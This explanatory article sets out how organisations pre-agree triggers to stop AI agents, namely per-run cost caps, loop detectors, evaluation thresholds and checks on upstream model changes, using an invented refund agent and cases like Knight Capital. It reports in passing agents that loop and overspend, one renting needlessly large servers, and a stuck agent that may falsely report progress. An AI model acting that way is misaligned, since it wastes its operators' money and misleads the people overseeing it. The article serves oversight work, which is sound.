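# Pre-agreed intervention triggers for AI systems: runaway agent costs, evaluation thresholds and upstream model changes

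## What an intervention trigger consists of

An intervention trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, under which an organisation steps in when an automated system starts to go wrong. It specifies what the organisation measures, which person or program must act on the result, how soon they must act, what they must do, and what has to be true before normal operation resumes. Three kinds of event commonly call for intervention in AI systems: an agent repeats the same work and runs up a bill, the share of correct decisions drops too low, or the supplier of the underlying model changes it. Organisations agree on the response beforehand mainly to avoid arguing about it during an incident.

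### Models, agents and metered use

A model here is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes in text and produces text in reply. It processes text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The usual rule of thumb, repeated in Puter's *Claude API Pricing*, is that a token is about four characters of English. The provider, the company that serves the model over the internet, charges for every input token and charges a higher rate for every output token. Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest models on sale in late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The provider's customer is an organisation that builds one of its own jobs on such a model. A workflow is that job, including its prompts, tools and checks.

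An agent runs a model repeatedly during a task, whereas a simple chatbot runs it once per question. The model chooses an action, such as looking up an order, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Each cycle is called a turn, and a run is one attempt at a task. A run normally stops when the task is complete. Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes a guide by Anthropic that says it is also common to include a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of turns. Without one, the loop has no built-in limit, and every turn costs money.

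The software around the model is called the harness. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, describes a coding agent as "the model plus everything you build around it", including prompts, tools, feedback loops and recovery paths. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions and uses tools. An action is therefore only a proposal until the harness carries it out, so the harness is the natural place for a customer to install a stop.

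The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer gets only a model name, the replies and a token count. The customer cannot inspect the model or the provider's systems around it, and the name may not always lead to the same version. *Manage*, part of the AI risk playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that third-party components can add opacity, and with it risk. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from three workshops with over 250 participants, some of whom described struggling to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. The customer is mostly limited to what Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls black-box monitoring, which means testing the behaviour that a user could see.

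### A refund agent

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same from here on. An online shop uses an agent to decide 2,000 refund requests a day. In a normal run, the agent reads the shopper's message, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy and approves or refuses the refund. Each run takes ten turns and costs $0.42, so a normal day costs $840.

Suppose for simplicity that the provider charges a flat $3 per million tokens for both input and output. Then $0.42 pays for 140,000 tokens, or an average of 14,000 per turn. That seems high for a complaint about a pair of shoes, but the harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, so later turns use many more tokens than early ones.

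The shop also keeps a reference set of 400 past requests for which staff have agreed the right answer. The agent decides 376 of them correctly, or 94%. If live requests resemble the set, the agent gets about 120 decisions wrong every day, which the shop has decided to accept. Each percentage point of accuracy lost adds another 20 wrong decisions a day. Running the agent on the whole set costs $168 at the normal price per run, a fifth of a day's spending, so the shop can afford to do it regularly but not every hour.

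### The six parts

A complete trigger has these parts:

- Signal: the quantity or event that someone or something watches, such as the cost of a run.
- Threshold: the value of the signal at which the agreed action becomes due.
- Recipient: the named person, role or program that gets the signal and has the authority to act on it.
- Deadline: how long the recipient has.
- Action: what the recipient does, in enough detail that nobody has to design it on the day.
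- Restart condition: what must be true before normal operation resumes, and who confirms it.

Most of the six parts appear in a US nuclear regulation that dates from 1968. Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, a reactor has safety limits on important process variables. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the matter and record the cause. The operator may not resume until the Commission authorises it. A plant manager has no discretion to dismiss the reading. The paragraph on safety limits gives no time limit in minutes for the shutdown, so that part has to come from somewhere else.

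Several familiar arrangements look like triggers but lack some of these parts. An alert can notify someone that a threshold has been crossed, but it stops nothing by itself. Google has its engineers ask several questions about any new alert, including whether they can act on it.

A dashboard is weaker still, because it works only while somebody is looking at it. Google says its reliability teams avoid setups that require a person to watch a screen for problems. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes people running several coding agents at once, who looked from session to session for a spinner that had stopped. They occasionally found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question. Even with all the sessions in one view, they were unsure which one needed attention.

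Software enforces a hard limit by refusing the next step, with no human decision. A hard limit can serve as a trigger whose recipient is a program and whose deadline is immediate. Nuclear plants use hard limits too, and the regulation requires operators to set automatic protective devices to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit. Google has a good rule for when to prefer this form, which is that an alert should not page an engineer if it only ever needs a robotic response. But a hard limit needs a signal that software can read immediately, such as cost. The correctness of a refund decision mostly doesn't qualify, because somebody has to know the right answer first. When a limit stops a run, the shopper is still waiting, so somebody has to pick up the request.

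Performance targets cause more confusion, because they contain a number that looks like a threshold. The shop might well write "94% correct" into its annual goals. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for reliability, and Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls one that nobody has agreed how to use "an SLO without teeth". Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) shows how to attach an agreed response to a target. A service with a 99.9% target and a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target, and the chief technology officer settles disputes. This policy is nearly a complete trigger, but it sets no deadline for the halt to take effect.

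A response-time target is also easy to mistake for a deadline. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for rules that software can read and enforce on agents, gives an example for medical triage. Detectors in the example fire when the agent's confidence falls below 0.8, when any vital sign is missing, or when intake takes longer than 300 seconds. The rules also set a target of 15 minutes for handing a case to a clinician and having it reviewed. This target is a median over 30 days, so the system could meet it even if half the patients waited longer, some of them far longer. The rules are much stricter about a few events, such as the agent issuing a diagnosis on its own, which trigger a prepared plan for backing the system out.

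A general incident plan covers who leads, who writes to customers and who keeps the log once somebody has declared an incident. It usually doesn't specify which reading counts as an incident. A trigger specifies this for a single signal, and the response can then follow the plan.

### What fails when a part is missing

The best-documented case did not involve AI. On 1 August 2012, the automatic order router of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examined the firm's controls one by one in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new code, and the old code on that server could no longer detect when an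 order was complete. Like a runaway agent, it kept sending orders for 212 customer orders that had already been filled.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so the signal effectively had no recipient. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the event. That is a judgement in hindsight, but the first messages arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened.

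Once trading began, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in a holding account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, so viewers had to remember it, and under heavy volume the screen ran late and showed wrong figures. Staff also could not quickly tell where the position came from, because the account mixed several sources. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have identified the fault, since 212 went in and millions came out, but Knight had no control that did this.

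The holding account had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatic happened when the account passed it. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in one direction and $3.15 billion in the other. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic stops for certain strategies, but the router had none. The technology staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for a repair while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. If the firm had agreed on an action beforehand, even one as crude as "disconnect the router", the staff would not have had to devise one while Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute.

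Most missing deadlines cause harm more slowly. In a scenario from Google Cloud, a reliability team escalates a rise in errors to the developers after about seven days. The developers form a theory about the cause and ship a fix, which reaches users on day 16 but does not work. By then, two weeks of daily releases have piled up and undoing them is impractical. If the team had set a date to roll back unless the errors had gone away, it could have done so while rolling back was still practical.

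Restart conditions get the least attention, perhaps because people are relieved by the time they restart a system. Knight had an example in October 2011, ten months before its big loss. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. For AI systems, NIST similarly recommends criteria that a component must meet before an organisation redeploys it.

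Knight's successor company later installed automatic shutdowns at preset thresholds, automated alerts and an emergency response centre, according to a letter from its chief executive to clients, reported in City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*. AI systems still have the same gaps. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly, and asked "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These remarks correspond closely to a trigger's threshold, action and recipient, but they come from notes and cannot show how many organisations have the problem.

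### A first draft for the refund agent

Here is what the shop might write after one meeting. Every threshold, deadline and restart condition in the table is a guess.

| | Signal | Threshold | Recipient | Deadline | Action | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Cost so far of a single run | $2.10, five times normal | The harness | Before the next call to the model | End the run and pass the request to refund staff | An engineer has read the log before anyone resubmits the request |
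| Evaluation score | Share of the 400 reference cases decided correctly, measured every Monday | Below 92% (367 cases or fewer) | The refunds manager | One working day | Pause the agent; staff decide requests by hand | A new pass over the set scores 94% or better |
| Upstream change | A notice from the provider about the model the agent uses | Any such notice | The engineer on call | Two working days | Stop other changes to the agent and run the reference set on the changed model | The set scores 92% or better |

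Simple arithmetic is enough to find some weaknesses in these triggers. The spending row caps the cost of each run but not the daily total, so 2,000 runs that each stopped just short of $2.10 would cost almost $4,200, five times the usual bill, without firing the trigger. In the evaluation row, the agent has to get nine more cases wrong than usual before the trigger fires, and the shop has not yet checked whether chance could explain a difference of that size. If accuracy really fell by two points just after a Monday test, the shop would make about 40 extra wrong decisions a day for a week, plus another day while the manager's deadline ran.

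The action in that row may also be unrealistic. Deciding 2,000 requests by hand at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, or a full shift for about 21 people, and a company that bought an agent to do this work may no longer employ them.

The upstream row has the largest gap because it depends entirely on the provider sending a notice. If the provider changes the model without sending one, the trigger in that row never fires.

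## Why organisations decide before the signal arrives

The shop could do without the table. It could employ capable people, have them keep an eye on the agent, and trust them to decide what to do when something goes wrong. That would spare it a set of thresholds that are mostly guesses. The case for agreeing on a response beforehand depends on four premises:

1. When the signal comes, the people in charge are short of time or have reasons to carry on.
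2. Delay costs more than further deliberation gains.
3. The organisation can specify the relevant signal beforehand.
4. The organisation will do what it agreed.

The argument depends on all four, and they can hold for one kind of event but not for another. The shop could be right to decide in advance how to respond to a runaway bill, but wrong to do the same for a small drop in accuracy.

### Pressure to carry on

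Aviation has good data on how people decide under pressure. Under typical airline procedures, a pilot should go around (break off the landing and try again) if the approach to the runway is unstable, perhaps because the aircraft is too fast or too high. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those.

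FlightGlobal reported that crews who carried on scored lower than crews who went around on all nine of the project's measures of situational awareness, and that they discussed possible threats significantly less. If that is right, the crews who most needed to stop were also the least likely to notice that they should.

In an office, the pressure comes more from incentives than from lack of time. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that companies judge developers largely on how fast they ship new code, and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. Without an agreed measure, the balance between the two groups may depend only on which one negotiates better. At the shop, the manager who bought the refund agent will not want to pause it, and neither will the staff who would have to take over its work.

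Some situations reward judgement on the spot, though. A stock market circuit breaker halts all trading once an index has fallen by a set amount. In the US, the first halt comes at 7% and lasts 15 minutes. Falling prices triggered it four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic in 2020. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey interviews Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, who found no obvious signs in the data that the market had stopped working and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. An experienced person watching the market might have left it open.

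But each unnecessary halt lasted only 15 minutes, and a trigger like this gives people time to think while the system is doing no further damage. This is a good answer to the objection as long as stopping causes little disruption and is easy to undo, which isn't always the case.

### What delay costs

Delay was ruinous for Knight Capital. In 45 minutes, its router built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account holding them would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Nobody could have reacted that quickly, so only a hard limit would have worked.

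Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for a repair instead of disconnecting the router. Disconnecting a healthy router by mistake would have delayed some customers' orders and cost Knight some fees. The actual losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC also found 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

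Knight is a risky case to generalise from, because it is famous for having gone so badly. Regulators don't write orders about the times when staff hesitate for ten minutes, find a harmless cause and carry on.

Stopping also has drawbacks. According to *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018), when Google freezes releases over an event like Black Friday, developers keep writing code, the changes pile up, and unusually many failures follow in the week after the freeze.

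Each day, a two-point fall in the refund agent's accuracy means 40 extra wrong decisions, and a pause means about 167 hours of manual work. If staff are about as accurate as the agent normally is, a pause would take a little over four hours of work for each extra mistake it avoided. Unless a wrong refund decision does a lot of damage, the shop would do better to leave the agent running for a day or two while somebody looks for the cause. The automatic pause in the shop's first draft therefore looks like a mistake.

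Knight is also an imperfect comparison for AI agents in three ways. Knight lost about $170,000 a second, whereas the refund agent costs $840 on a normal day, so the shop usually has more time. Knight's losses showed up in an account immediately, but a wrong refund decision looks like a right one until somebody checks it. Knight also owned the faulty program, so its engineers could at least read the code, which the shop cannot do with a provider's model.

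### Failures that nobody foresaw

One objection to pre-agreed triggers is that the worst failures are the ones nobody thought to write a rule for. Knight's failure came from a sequence of changes that nobody would have put on a list of things to watch for. In 2003 the firm stopped using a feature of its router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 it reused Power Peg's old on/off switch for a new feature, and the one server that still had the old code started trading.

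A hard limit on Knight's account would have stopped the router whatever the cause, because it would have measured the result. Knight did have a control for one particular kind of error. It kept order prices within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble, because Knight had received them before the market opened. The SEC also criticised the firm for responding to earlier incidents with changes that would prevent only the exact same problem.

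Dave Rensin, a senior director at Google, similarly says in *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin* that users care about symptoms, not causes. They notice that a transaction is slow but don't care how busy the processor is. For the refund agent, the cost of a run is a better signal than a list of known bugs that could make it loop.

This reply works only for failures that change a signal the organisation already measures. Suppose the agent starts to refuse valid claims from shoppers who write in Spanish. Its spending stays normal, and if only five of the 400 reference cases are in Spanish, the score falls by about one percentage point at most, so no trigger in the shop's table fires. For such cases, the shop needs someone with the authority to stop the agent for a reason the table doesn't list.

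An organisation that decides in advance can also look for gaps in its policy before a real incident. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, recommend testing a draft policy on invented incidents to find edge cases and unclear wording.

### Measures that people can game

Even a well-chosen signal can stop being useful once it becomes a target, because people then have a reason to influence it. This is often called Goodhart's law.

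The simplest way to game a number is to lie about it, and Rensin thinks people do this when managers keep asking for more improvement than is achievable. People can also change what gets counted. Thurgood's example policy has separate clauses for errors the team wrongly left out and errors it counted even though no user suffered, so he evidently expected disputes about both.

Hilton and colleagues point out that if a team's allowance of failures resets every calendar month, using it up on day 1 means a month without releases, while using it up on day 28 may have no effect. A team that knows this has a reason to save its risky releases for the end of the month. Hilton and colleagues recommend counting failures over the last 30 days instead.

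At the shop, an engineer could adjust the agent's instructions until it got more of the 400 reference cases right. The score might rise from 91% to 95% without the agent getting any better at deciding live requests. Even an honest engineer might do this, because it is natural to fix the cases that failed. The shop can guard against it by having someone outside the team keep some of the cases secret and by checking a sample of live decisions.

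China's circuit breaker is a more troubling case, because it failed even though the signal was precise, the halts came on time and nobody falsified anything. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% threshold at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for about 13 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule from Friday.

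Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so cause it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever the news, so fewer people want to hold them as the threshold approaches, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. In US data from 2013 to 2020, volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market neared the threshold.

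The most detailed evidence on the Chinese case comes from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. They studied minute-by-minute data on futures, which are contracts that track the index. Sudden price jumps occurred in 0.48% of minutes in the ten trading days before the rule and in 1.60% while it was in force. Each percentage point that the index moved towards the 5% threshold added about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a jump in the next minute. They found no such relationship in a comparison period without the rule. Demand for immediate trades rose too, while the supply of offers stayed about the same.

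On the other hand, prices were no more likely to fall in a given minute near the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not increase. The result about jumps also depends on ten jumps in four days, which is very little data for a statistical model with fifteen explanatory variables. The effect was not statistically significant for one of the three indices tested.

Investors had another reason to sell that week. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders, which the government had imposed in July 2015, was due to expire on 8 January (Monash Lens, *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, 2017). Some analysts expected over a trillion yuan of shares to come onto the market. The regulator said the circuit breaker did more harm than good but was not the main reason for the slump (Fortune, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). It also admitted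 that the breaker had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The rush to sell was probably real, but nobody knows how much of the fall it caused.

Analysts at the time said that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. Chen likewise advises regulators to set thresholds according to how much a market normally moves, and to consider direct evidence of disorder as well as prices. The shop can apply this advice by setting its thresholds outside the agent's normal variation, so that chance alone rarely triggers them.

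The magnet effect applies less well to AI agents. Chinese traders knew the threshold, could move the index by selling, and stood to lose money in a halt. An agent that keeps repeating itself usually has no money at stake and no reason to hurry before its limit, but people dealing with it might have a reason to push it to that limit. If shoppers learned that long conversations are passed to refund staff, who are more generous, some would keep the agent talking.

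### Whether organisations keep their word

Google's error budgets, the idea behind the release freeze in Thurgood's policy, are a good example of a company binding itself in advance. An error budget is the amount of failure that a reliability target leaves over. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. While some of that remains, developers may release new features. Once they have spent it, releases freeze. (Google usually counts failed requests, since a service of its size is rarely down everywhere at once, but minutes are easier to follow.)

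Suppose a service fails for 20 minutes on 1 March and for 30 minutes on 10 March. The total of 50 minutes is 6.8 minutes over budget, so the freeze begins. On 31 March the first failure drops out of the 30-day window. The remaining 30 minutes are within budget, so releases can resume after a three-week freeze.

The freeze is a sensible response because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. As the budget runs low, developers also start asking for more testing themselves, because they do not want to lose their next launch. Google adds that this depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch.

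One risk is that an organisation can rewrite its own threshold. Google openly allows teams to loosen a target if they are struggling to launch features. When someone asked Rensin about an outage that had used perhaps 50 times the budget, he agreed that Google would probably not freeze features for years. He compared it to bankruptcy, where the company writes off the debt but must closely examine what went wrong. He said a target should change because of how users reacted, not because of what the company can afford.

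There is little data on how well other companies keep to their targets. In a Google survey of 572 professionals, 46% used reliability targets of this kind. About 90% of those who answered took some action after missing one, but the most common answer was "internal" action, which could mean a freeze or just a meeting. Another 12% said that missing a target prompts them to review it. They could be correcting a badly set target or loosening it to avoid missing it again, and the survey results don't show which.

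The evidence from pilots is more worrying because it shows that people under pressure carry on even when a rule tells them to stop. A NASA paper, *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, cites a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway. A decision to go around could have prevented 83% of them. Pilots presumably know that the rule matters, but most unstable approaches still end in a normal landing, so they learn from experience to ignore it. Greg Marshall of the Flight Safety Foundation told AIN (2017) that policies need to be realistic and management engaged.

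Knight was also subject to an SEC rule that, since July 2011, had required brokers to set capital thresholds in advance and block orders that would exceed them. Knight reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it met the rule, but it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that its monitoring screen could not block anything.

The surest way for organisations to make their promises harder to break is to let software enforce the threshold. They can also agree on exceptions beforehand and make them burdensome to use. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", a strictly limited right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze. Each use counts as a failure, and the company has to investigate what led to it. Thurgood's policy also schedules its next review for almost a year after its approval, which gives people a regular time to argue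 about the numbers. The shop could add a rule that no new threshold takes effect until the current breach is over.

A rule can also leave room for judgment, if the right people exercise it. In one of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios, a faulty component makes half of all requests fail for an hour. This uses about 70% of the 30-day error budget, and everyday errors take the service over the limit. The engineers have found and reversed the cause, so releases may continue if the reliability team judges a repeat unlikely. If nobody can find the cause, the team pauses feature releases after a week. Either way, the decision is kept separate from the people who want to ship. An AI developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model often lacks this separation, and far more money depends on its decision.

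Error budgets fit AI workflows imperfectly. A freeze works at Google because it stops the changes that cause most outages. If the shop freezes its own changes to the refund agent, the provider can still change the model.

### Which triggers survive

The upstream trigger in the shop's first draft fails on the third premise because the provider's notice may never come. The shop can instead base the trigger on something it measures itself, such as its results on the reference set.

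The shop should keep its triggers on evaluation scores but make them weaker than in its first draft. If the score falls below 92%, the refunds manager should have to decide by a set time whether to pause the agent, and the agent should pause if the manager hasn't decided by then. A much lower score could justify an immediate pause. At 80% the agent would make 280 extra wrong decisions a day, and avoiding each one would take about 36 minutes of staff time instead of four hours.

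Hard spending limits satisfy the four premises most easily. Software can read the cost of a run immediately, the limit works regardless of why the agent is repeating itself, and a clerk loses only about five minutes if a run is stopped by mistake. The main weakness is that someone can always raise the limit, so the shop should give that power to someone outside the team that runs the agent.

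## Spending triggers for agents that repeat themselves

A hard limit on the cost of a run is the easiest trigger in the shop's table to defend, but the $2.10 figure is still a guess. To choose a better number, the shop needs to know how fast a stuck agent spends money and which kinds of overspending a per-run limit would miss.

### How an agent gets stuck

The simplest loop starts when a tool fails. The refund agent looks up an order, the database returns an error, and the model makes the same request again. In a post about TokenOps, its system for controlling agent spending, Microsoft points out that no single call in such a run looks wrong. Each retry is a fairly sensible response to the error before it.

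Two agents can also get stuck in a loop with each other. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to check for fraud. The refund agent sends it a case, the fraud agent asks for more detail, and the refund agent replies by asking which detail it needs. Both are following their instructions, and neither is responsible for ending the conversation.

An agent may also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task. If one agent starts three subagents, each of those starts three more, and each of those does the same, 40 agents work on a single refund (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). At the normal $0.42 each, that refund costs $16.80 even if no agent repeats a step.

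### What a long run costs

The harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, so the cost of a stuck run accelerates. Let c be the number of tokens in the first call, which holds the instructions, the refund policy and the shopper's message. Let m be the number of tokens that each turn adds. Turn 1 sends c tokens, turn 2 sends c + m, and turn N sends c + (N − 1)m. Over N turns, the total is:

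input tokens = N·c + m·N(N − 1)/2

The second term is m times the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1). It grows roughly with the square of N, so doubling the length of an already long run makes it almost four times as expensive.

For the refund agent, c is 5,000 and m is 2,000. The illustrative price of $3 per million tokens matches the one Pike lists for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*. A normal run of ten turns uses 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens and costs $0.42. A stuck run of 200 turns uses 1 million + 39.8 million = 40.8 million tokens and costs $122, which is 291 times as much for 20 times as many turns.

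By an agent's 20th step, its operator has paid for the opening instructions 20 times but for the newest result only once. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* therefore overstates the cost when it says the same history has been paid for 20 times.

The formula leaves out caching discounts. It also leaves out output tokens, which makes the estimate too low, especially for models that reason at length before they answer. Microsoft cites research in which such models used about 20 times as many tokens as a plain model on a trivial question and were no more accurate.

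Caching can reduce the cost of a loop. Providers may charge less for input they have recently processed, and most of what a looping agent sends has been sent before. With a 90% discount on everything already sent, the stuck 200-turn run would cost about $13 and the normal run about $0.10, so the stuck run would still cost over 100 times as much.

TinyFish describes how some runaway runs used to stop by accident, when they filled the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in at once) and got an error. The refund agent would fill a 200,000-token window after 98 turns, having spent $30, and a million-token window after 498 turns, having spent $750. If the harness trims old messages when the window is nearly full, as some do, the run may never reach the limit.

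### Where each trigger stops the run

Suppose the order lookup fails on turn 4, and the agent repeats the identical call on every later turn. Each turn takes six seconds, so the run reaches turn 200 after 20 minutes. The thresholds below are again invented.

| Signal | Threshold | Run stops after | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | Three calls with the same result | Turn 6 | $0.18 |
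| No measurable progress | Ten turns without a new fact about the case | Turn 13 | $0.66 |
| Spend per minute | $2 in the last minute of the run | Turn 37 | $4.55 |
| Cost of the run | $5, checked before each call | Turn 38 | $4.79 |
| Account budget | $30,000 a month | Does not stop it | $122.40 |

The loop detector in the first row easily outperforms the other triggers, but only because this loop is so simple. An agent may reword its call each time. *Your Agent Loops Forever* (2026) gives the example of one that runs the same search fourteen times with slightly different phrasing. An agent can also alternate between two tools, so that no two calls in a row match. The harness can catch this alternation by counting matches over the last 20 or so calls.

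Some repetition is harmless. For example, an agent waiting for a courier to update a parcel's status has to keep checking. In TokenOps, the detector requires the same action and the same result to keep recurring. Before halting the run, it adds a correction to the model's next prompt, which costs little.

A progress signal catches the reworded searches, because fourteen of them may produce nothing new. For refunds, the harness could check off a short list, such as whether the agent has found the order, the delivery date and the relevant part of the policy. The harness should do this rather than the agent, since a stuck agent may still report progress. Progress is much harder to measure in open-ended work such as market research, because nobody can list in advance the facts the agent should find.

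The cap per run works whatever the cause, as long as the harness can add up the cost. After turn 38, the run has cost $4.79. The next call would add $0.24 and bring the total to $5.03, so the harness refuses it. The harness can work out the most a call could cost before sending it by counting the input and setting a maximum output length. If it checked only whether the run had already passed $5, turn 39 would go ahead. That hardly matters here, but it would if a single call cost several dollars.

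A cap on turns is simpler, and many tools for building agents include one. Microsoft objects that turns can differ enormously in cost. If a tool returns a 50,000-token document, each later turn costs an extra $0.15, but the turn count doesn't reflect the increase.

The cap also needs one shared tally of spending for the whole run. Microsoft's engineers tested a research agent that passed its findings to a second agent, which summarised them. The run had a budget of $2, but each agent kept its own tally from zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The engineers replaced the separate tallies with one that both agents read and updated. The same mistake would let the 40 agents described above spend $200 under the shop's $5 cap.

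Even a shared ledger can run slightly behind. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after each call, because a strict check every time would slow the agent down. An agent that makes one call at a time can't exceed the limit by much as a result, but forty agents calling at once could.

A spend-per-minute trigger adds little protection beyond the per-run cap when a single run is stuck. It is useful across the whole account, where it can detect hundreds of runs failing together while each is still under its own cap. But the threshold has to allow for busy hours, and a slow loop can stay below it indefinitely.

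The account budget performs worst in the table. A normal month costs $25,200, so a $30,000 budget leaves room for 39 stuck runs of 200 turns. Once the shop reaches the budget, the limit also stops healthy runs, and staff get 2,000 requests a day that they probably can't handle.

Microsoft goes further and overstates the problem, arguing that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway at all because it acts on a total known only afterwards. Its own comparison of tools lists three gateways, programs that sit between an agent and the provider, that can refuse a request once a team or project has used up its budget. However, these gateways usually can't tell which run is to blame.

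The shop still needs some limit on the account, because not all spending goes through its harness. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that thieves who steal a company's access to a model have run up more than $100,000 in a day. A thief has no reason to use the shop's harness, so a cap inside it would not limit that spending.

### Daily totals and late bills

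An alert on total daily spending can miss stuck runs, though many companies would start with one because the total is already on the bill. Suppose the shop sets its alert at $1,260, which is 150% of its normal $840. On a day with three stuck runs of 200 turns each, those runs cost $367.20 and the other 1,997 cost $838.74. The total is $1,205.94, so the alert doesn't go off. If this happened every day, the shop would waste about $11,000 a month without being alerted. On a quiet day with 1,500 requests, the alert would miss even five stuck runs.

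The alert becomes more useful once the $5 cap is in place. Each stuck run then costs at most $4.37 more than a normal one, so it would take at least 97 stuck runs to push an ordinary day past $1,260. If the alert fires, something has gone wrong on a large scale, the shop is unusually busy, or somebody is spending money outside the harness.

A daily total may also arrive too late. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers reports practitioners' warnings that cloud billing runs roughly a day behind what agents spend. That delay was tolerable when overspending meant that an employee had forgotten to switch off a server, but an agent that spends $50,000 an hour could spend $1.2 million in that time.

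In May 2026, an agent scanning DN42, a hobbyists' computer network, ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon's cloud service in 24 hours. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five large servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. A cap on tokens would not have limited this bill, because the agent spent the money on servers.

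A better trigger for such an agent responds to the action that costs money. InfoQ (2026), which published Wiggers's article, recommends giving each agent its own cloud account, blocking large server types in that account, and sending an alert whenever the agent tries to start a server. These controls take effect when the agent requests a server, so they don't depend on the bill.

Customers can also mistake a budget for a hard limit. Morales reported in Tom's Hardware on a Google Cloud customer who had a $7 budget and woke up to a bill of $18,000. An attacker had found a forgotten key to the account and sent 60,000 requests, which pushed the bill past a $1,400 spending cap. Before relying on any such setting, the shop should set it to a few dollars on a test account and deliberately exceed it to see what happens.

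A prepaid balance forces an agent to stop when the money runs out, but automatic refills remove that limit. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, had set his balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it was empty. He checked his usage while out to dinner and found that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000.

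Jenkins blamed the choice of model and conversations that drifted as he encouraged the agent. The agent wasn't in a strict loop, so a detector for repeated calls might have found nothing. Many of Jenkins's staff have spending limits and must ask for approval to exceed them, but he had no such limit himself.

### An hour, eleven days and a survey

The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour is a real case, reported in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it, citing a news story, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). A global financial company had assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. With no attacker involved,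 the agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services.

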